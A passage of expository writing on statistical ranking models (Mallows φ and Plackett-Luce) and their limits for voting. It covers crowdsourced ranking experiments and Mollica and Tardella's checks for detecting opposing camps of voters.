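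Lasting differences between voters' rankings need not reflect differences in taste. A voter who believes a false rumour about a candidate will make the same mistake twice, and one who remembers the first ballot may copy it. Procaccia and Shah suggest also asking voters how likely they are to prefer one candidate to another. Their aim is to combine uncertain votes, but the answers would also show how far voters' own reported doubts account for a high φ. In the 1997 Irish presidential poll, age and satisfaction with the government helped predict which group a voter belonged to, which careless mistakes alone would not explain.

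Tasks with known answers give the most direct evidence of whether voters are wrong. Mao and colleagues used two such tasks, the dot pictures and sliding-tile puzzles that workers ranked from fewest to most moves needed to solve them. They collected about 3,200 rankings for each task, with about 20 voters ranking each set of four pictures or puzzles. They compared the results with simulations in which voters made mistakes according to Condorcet's model or Thurstone's, which has normally distributed noise.

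In the simulations, plurality was consistently the worst rule for finding the best of the four candidates. With real voters it was never the worst, and Borda's rule, which did well in the simulations, was consistently among those with the most mistakes. Mao and colleagues expected the puzzle voters to differ from the models because their effort varied enormously. Most compared the puzzles in their heads, while a few wrote programs to solve them. The dots results surprised the researchers more, because workers on that task seemed about equally able. Differing tastes could not explain the disagreement here, but the standard models still led to wrong predictions about which voting rule would work best. So even when φ measures voters' mistakes, it does not show what kind of mistakes they make.

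### Reading Plackett-Luce strengths

A single set of Plackett-Luce strengths also misrepresents the 70–30 electorate. The maximum likelihood strengths of a, b and c, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.52, 0.36 and 0.12. These are the model's shares of first places, so it predicts that 36% of voters rank b first, when none do. The strength of b is this high because no voter ranks b last. With a 50–50 split, a and c are equally strong, and b is √2 times as strong as either, since x = √2 maximises x/((1 + x)(2 + x)). The fitted model then predicts that b gets the most first places, 41%.

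Near-equal strengths have at least three possible explanations. The voters may be indifferent. They may see large differences between the candidates but judge them badly, since the strengths depend only on the ratio between the gap in quality and the noise. A gap of 1 with Gumbel noise of scale 10 gives the same strengths as a gap of 0.01 with noise of scale 0.1, and in both cases 52.5% of voters prefer the better candidate. Or groups of voters may have opposing preferences that cancel out in the fit. If half the voters have strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for a, b and c and the other half have 1, 2 and 4, a single model fitted to all of them has strengths of 1, 1.06 and 1.

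Repeated rankings help to detect the groups, because members of a group will tend to favour the same candidates again. Repetition does not distinguish indifference from poor judgement, since both produce unstable rankings. Allowing ties would help to distinguish them, as would giving voters more information, which should make a poor judge more consistent but not an indifferent voter.

Mollica and Tardella propose two checks that need only the ballots. The first uses their proof that, under a Plackett-Luce model, the order of the candidates by first places is the reverse of their order by last places. In the example with cancelling groups, b has the fewest first places and also the fewest last places, 29% of each, so the property fails. The second tests the independence assumption by checking whether voters choose one candidate over another at the same rate at every stage of filling the ballot.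 In the example, half of all voters rank a above b, but only 40% of those who put c first do so.

In simulations with 5 to 15 candidates and 300 to 600 voters, Mollica and Tardella found that the check on first and last places rarely detected that votes came from other models. One of those models, the Mallows model, has the same first-and-last property, so the check had little chance of rejecting it. The simulations give little evidence about whether the check can detect camps of voters, because none of the simulated electorates contained camps.

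The independence test also needs enough voters. In the example, it uses only the 36% who put c first. With 1,000 voters in total, the gap between 50% and 40% is almost four standard errors, but with 100 it is little more than one, and the two opposed groups would look like voters with no strong preferences.
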